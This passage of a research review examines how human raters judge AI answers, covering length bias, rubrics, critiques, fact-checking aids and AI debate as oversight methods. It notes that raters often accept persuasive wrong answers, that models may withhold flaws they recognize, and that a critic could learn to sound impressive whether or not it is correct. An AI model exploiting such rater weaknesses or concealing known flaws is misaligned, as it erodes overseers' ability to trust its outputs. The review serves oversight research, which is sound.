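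However, the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the weaker answer in 300 pairs with a new version that was longer than the excellent one, and had 12 of the lawyers judge those pairs again. The lawyers preferred the excellent answer 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent originally.

If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the average of the two figures estimates what would happen with equal lengths:

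(70.3 + 43.7) ÷ 2 = 57.0 percent

About two-thirds of the original advantage over a coin toss was therefore associated with length. The remaining advantage could plausibly be anywhere from less than one point to 13 points. Some of the effect of length may be legitimate, since a longer legal memo can cover more exceptions. The rewritten answers may also have improved in other ways.

The estimate of 57.0 percent is close to the 54.2 percent for rubrics, so overall preference might have had little advantage over rubrics if the answers had been equally long. This remains uncertain because the lawyers did not score the longer replacements with rubrics, and their original rubric scores may also have depended on length.

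The experiment also doesn't show which method helps lawyers catch more false statements, because Yang and colleagues varied the general quality of the answers instead of planting errors. Researchers could test this by inserting known legal mistakes into otherwise similar answers and counting how many the lawyers catch with each method.

### Can style still affect rubric scores?

A rubric can favor long answers even when every mark is correct. If it gives points for naming four possible causes of a symptom, an answer that lists 15 causes will probably earn more points than one that explains the two most likely. Penalties for irrelevant or misleading content can reduce this advantage. Yang and colleagues also cite research on essay marking in which graders' overall impressions affected their scores on individual criteria.

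*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between length and human scores in a collection of essays with a single overall score, and correlations of 0.37 and 0.18 in two other collections. The difference might mean that some scoring methods make graders less sensitive to length, but the collections contain different essays, and the longer ones may have been better in some of them.

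Most of the direct evidence on style comes from AI judges. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) compared the same concise, good answer with worse answers in different styles. Judges using rubrics generally chose correctly less often when the worse answer was longer or had more formatting, partly because some rubrics included unnecessary stylistic requirements. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), likewise reports that detailed rubrics help with reasoning tasks but can make judgments of code worse when they add irrelevant criteria.

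Well-chosen criteria may make a trained model depend less on length to win comparisons. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) trained one model on preferences that an AI judge had labeled with rubrics, and another using a standard reward model. Adjusting for style raised the first model's win rate from 54.2 to 57.0 percent and lowered the second's from 55.1 to 50.3 percent. But the rubrics included clarity and conciseness as criteria, so they may have partly replaced a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones.

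## Do expertise, checking time, tools and opposing arguments help?

Expertise, checking time, tools and opposing arguments help mainly when they give raters information that the answer doesn't contain. In two experiments, search results and passages from sources raised accuracy by 4 and 14 percentage points without making people more likely to accept an AI model's mistakes. Correct AI explanations helped people, but incorrect ones badly misled them. More time, better pay and opposing arguments had smaller or less certain benefits.

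Almost none of these experiments varied the style of the answers, so the rest can't directly show whether a procedure makes raters rely less on style. The closest substitute measure is how well people do when the AI is wrong, since anyone who believes whatever sounds convincing will do badly on those cases.

### Training people to spot lies

People learn to detect lies better from training on what speakers say than from training on how they look and sound. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained and untrained judges, with 3,614 judges in total. The table shows how much training improved accuracy, in standard deviations, a measure of how much judges' scores normally vary.

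| Content of the training | Studies | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker says | 7 | 0.65 |
| The speaker's behavior and voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| Feedback on each judgment | 4 | 0.19 |
| A combination of these | 9 | 0.34 |

Training improved judges' performance by 0.33 standard deviations overall, which would put the average trained judge ahead of about 63 percent of untrained ones. Training on content would put the average judge ahead of about 74 percent. The benefit of feedback disappeared when one unusual study was left out.

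Training mostly helped people recognize lies. In the 11 studies that reported truths and lies separately, accuracy rose by 0.42 on lies and barely changed on truths (0.06). Programs that taught signs of honesty improved accuracy on truths by 0.78, but all of them also focused on content, so it is unclear which feature caused the improvement.

Programs of 20 minutes or less had no effect, while longer ones had moderate effects. The true benefit may be smaller than reported, because the average improvement was 0.37 in published studies and 0.20 in unpublished ones.

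### Questioning that uses known evidence

Interviewers can gain much more by holding back evidence until a suspect has given an account, a technique known as the strategic use of evidence. Sandham (2020) explains in *Improving professional observers veracity judgments* that the interviewer first lets the person describe events without interruption. Suppose the police have footage of a suspect in a shop shortly before a theft. An innocent customer will probably mention having been there. A thief who doesn't know about the footage may deny having been there, which gives the interviewer a contradiction between the account and the evidence.

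In an experiment with 82 police trainees and 82 mock suspects, trainees who had learned the technique judged correctly 85.4 percent of the time, compared with 56.1 percent for the others. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) likewise found that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more when interviewers reveal it late or gradually. It also warns that small studies may have exaggerated some of the effects.

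Hartwig and Bond recommend this kind of questioning, but it requires evidence that the suspect doesn't know about and someone trained to use it.

A rater can do something similar by questioning a model and looking for contradictions. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and an invented language with an AI model. The model was right 75 percent of the time when the researchers asked it the same questions directly. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, they drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model simply argued for the right answer this time.

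Overall, the participants were right 71 percent of the time, slightly less often than the model alone. Recchia and colleagues also point out that looking for contradictions won't expose a model's errors if its answers are wrong but consistent.

### Subject experts

Professional experience with liars does little to improve lie detection, but subject knowledge lets a rater check an answer against what they already know. Such knowledge should help most with errors that look plausible to an outsider. Wu and Aji's more educated raters penalized serious errors far more than crowd workers did, but these educated raters weren't necessarily experts on the topics.

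Skilled raters still miss many errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid programmers to review ChatGPT's code after other programmers had hidden subtle bugs in it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. AI reviewers caught many more of the bugs, even though the programmers who planted them had tried to choose bugs that an AI reviewer would sometimes miss.

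McAleese and colleagues think the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. Some reviewers also lacked knowledge they needed, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, so an expert's specialty has to match the task quite closely. The study had no novice group, so we can't tell from it how much the reviewers' experience helped. At 50 minutes per example, a reviewer would finish fewer than 10 in an eight-hour day.

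### More time and pay for correct verdicts

People given time to investigate don't necessarily do better than the model. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Their own answers were right 74 percent of the time. A second group also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up, and their answers were right 73 percent of the time.

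Participants could have done just as well by accepting every answer without research. Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Each participant worked for about 16 hours and cost at least $840, at $17.50 per question.

The first 67 participants earned the same whether they were right or wrong. The other 39 could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. The group without suggestions scored 74 percent under both pay schemes, while the group with suggestions scored 72 percent with flat pay and 75 percent with the bonus. The researchers changed the instructions at the same time and didn't assign the pay schemes at random, so this is weak evidence about the effect of pay. Wen and colleagues' raters also earned bonuses for correct verdicts, but they still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers about the reading passages.

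### Search results, explanations and citations

Reading sources takes longer than reading an AI explanation, but it protects people better when the AI is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were true. Each group of 16 received different help. The table shows how often each group was right on claims that ChatGPT explained correctly and on claims that it got wrong. For comparison, it includes groups that didn't see ChatGPT's explanation.

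| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | not given |

Overall accuracy was 59 percent with the claim alone, 73 percent with the passages and 74 percent with the explanation. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. Many said that it looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it. An evaluator who looked only at the overall averages would miss these errors and choose the explanation because it was faster.

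A better model would make this problem harder to see. If people kept responding as they did here, the explanation would produce higher overall accuracy than the passages whenever the model was right more than about 70 percent of the time:

0.87 × *p* + 0.35 × (1 − *p*) > 0.79 × *p* + 0.54 × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of claims the model gets right. If *p* is 95 percent, people would judge about 84 percent of claims correctly with the explanation and 78 percent with the passages, but they would still accept about two-thirds of the model's mistakes.

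Adding citations didn't reliably help people judge ChatGPT's mistakes. When people received both the explanation and the passages it cited, their accuracy on those mistakes was 43 percent, not reliably better than the 35 percent without passages or citations. Participants who saw only the explanation often found quotations persuasive, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. So a citation can make an answer more believable without making the reader more accurate. Participants who received the passages had them on the same page as the explanation, and a rater who has to open a link may be even less likely to check.

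Raters may do better if they see the evidence an AI fact-checker found but not its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on sentences that Google's Gemini had written in response to users. They focused on 280 sentences for which their AI fact-checker had low confidence.

Raters working alone were right 69.3 percent of the time, and 73.3 percent when they saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations. On sentences that the fact-checker judged correctly, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. On sentences it misjudged, accuracy went from 61.5 to 64.0 percent, which could be chance. Raters who also saw the verdict and reasoning were right at least 84 percent of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than raters working alone when it was wrong.

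In a later round, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made raters less accurate. Unaided raters were right 82.7 percent of the time on the full set of 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1 percent in the first round. Jain and colleagues attribute this improvement to practice. But raters across all conditions averaged about 13 ratings an hour in the later round, compared with 25 in the first, so the unaided raters may have improved partly because they took longer.

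A reference answer can save raters from searching for the facts themselves. When McAleese and colleagues gave raters a description of the known bug, the raters agreed more about which code review was better. They could look for a specific finding instead of deciding which review sounded more expert. However, someone has to establish the facts and write the reference first, and it helps only with the errors it covers.

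### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Raters can also commit to their own answer before they see the model's. Jain and colleagues cite 2021 research by Buçinca and others suggesting that this can reduce overreliance on AI. Attempting the question takes time, however, and is useful only if the rater knows enough to make a reasonable attempt. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people's initial answers were right only 55 percent of the time.

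Giving an initial answer does not strongly protect people against a persuasive argument. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 and then questioned an AI adviser that the researchers had told to argue for one side. People who started with the right answer kept it in only 49 percent of sessions when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Everyone gave an initial answer, though, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done even worse without one.

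### Test items and feedback

Evaluators can mix in answers with known errors to estimate each rater's false acceptance rate. They could also plant the same error in an assertive answer and a cautious one, which would directly measure how much raters rely on style.

A few test items aren't enough to judge one rater. If a rater catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent. If the rater catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to 53 to 67 percent. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. In McAleese and colleagues' comparison, the planted bugs were more serious and harder for people to find than the natural bugs, which raters had already caught once.

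Telling raters whether they were right may improve their scores without giving them a general skill. In *Producing deception detection expertise*, people judged whether speakers in videos were truthful and then learned the answer. Their accuracy rose from about 69 to 89 percent over the first five sets of videos, then fell to 46 percent on the sixth. They may have learned features of the earlier videos that no longer helped. Raters who get feedback on the same few kinds of planted error could have a similar problem, so evaluators need to test them on new kinds.

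### AI-written critiques

A critique can point a rater to an error that smooth writing hides. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), raters who received eight AI-written critiques of each summary found 50 percent more flaws than raters without help. OpenAI also had people write misleading summaries with important but subtle flaws. Critiques raised the share of these flaws that raters spotted from 27 to 45 percent, though raters still missed more than half. Because these summaries were meant to look sound, this result is better evidence than the overall gain that critiques make raters rely less on appearances.

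The summaries took people only about 10 minutes to evaluate, so the experiment didn't test work that was too difficult for them. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of computer code, using a model called CriticGPT. On code with natural errors, raters preferred AI-written critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no benefit.

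CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques tended to contain more real problems, but also more false alarms and trivial complaints. Programmers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. So they helped mainly by rejecting bad criticism, which takes time and some knowledge of the code.

A critique, like the answer it criticizes, can be persuasive and wrong. McAleese and colleagues recognized that style affects which critiques people prefer, and they used planted bugs partly to give raters a fixed fact to check. Without such a check, training a critic on human preferences could teach it to write critiques that sound impressive whether or not they are correct.

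### Debate between AI models

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Supporters hope that each model will expose the other's false claims, so that the judge can recognize errors they couldn't have found alone. The usual comparison is with a single AI adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these studies. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about stories. In 2023, Julian Michael and others found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read. In 2024, Khan and others found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges under similar conditions. Kenton and others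 used AI judges that year and found that debate had no consistent advantage over the judge answering directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

Two later studies measured people's accuracy before and after a debate.

| Study and procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
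| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Both groups gained about seven points from debate. Each session took about 11 minutes, and the debaters had reference sources to cite.

The comparison with one adviser may make debate look better than it would be in practice, because the adviser was wrong about half the time. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that people ended up right in about 84 percent of sessions with a correct adviser and 37 percent with an incorrect one. If people responded the same way to an adviser who was right more than about 70 percent of the time, they would do better with that adviser than with a debate, although they would still accept most of the adviser's mistakes.

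Carro and colleagues used unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person read one debate, with three short arguments from each side. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. This helps explain why the debate group started below 50 percent, and it means some of the improvement could have come from people changing their answers at random. Judging by the percentages, that group had about 92 people, too few to be confident that their final 57.6 percent is better than guessing.

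Combining votes from several people who had read a debate seemed to help. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent with a simple vote, and from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion after the debate added nothing, so evaluators may do better to collect independent verdicts without a discussion.

Simpler versions of debate mainly help people when the model's preferred answer is wrong. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who read arguments for both answers before talking to the model were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who didn't. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the advantage was clear on questions the model had answered wrongly. In Si and colleagues' study, arguments for both sides raised accuracy from 35 to 56 percent when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from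 87 to 73 percent when that explanation was right. Jain and colleagues found that opposing AI verdicts neither helped nor misled raters, who may have ignored them.

Opposing arguments also don't stop people from judging by persuasiveness. In Si and colleagues' study, people most often said they had chosen the side whose argument seemed stronger. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT's argument for the claim cited Wikipedia as ranking him third, and its argument against cited Wikipedia as ranking him fifth. Both arguments sounded authoritative, and readers could only tell which was right by checking the source.

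Results for AI judges are mixed and can't be used to predict how people will do. In Carro and colleagues' tests without added beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after it read debates, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Rahman and colleagues' AI judges were right 78.5 percent of the time when given human-like backgrounds and beliefs, and 69.8 percent without them.

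### When raters can't check the work

Evaluators can leave the easier cases to an AI and assign people the cases where people are still more accurate. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62 percent. They sent the other sentences to several people, who saw the AI's quotations but not its verdict. Accuracy across the full set was 91.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone.

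This worked because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and because people did better than the AI on the sentences that were difficult for it. The researchers could confirm both only because they already had reliable answers. If a model is confidently wrong about something nobody has checked, the procedure will let the mistake through.

AI helpers from the same generation of models may not reveal every flaw either. OpenAI's 2022 study found that models could recognize flaws in their own answers that they failed to explain in a critique, and this gap didn't seem to be smaller in larger models. In an undated post about AI code review, OpenAI notes that its test included only problems people had already found. A person still has to check whether any new problem an AI reviewer reports is real.

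Debate may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games, which found that debate worked best but that every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

Raters can still check parts of work that is too difficult for them to judge as a whole. They may be able to confirm that a quotation appears in its source, run a program on new inputs or test a prediction later. They should also be able to withhold a verdict. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments that people made with at least 85 percent confidence after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 75.0 percent, but only 27.6 percent of the judgments remained.
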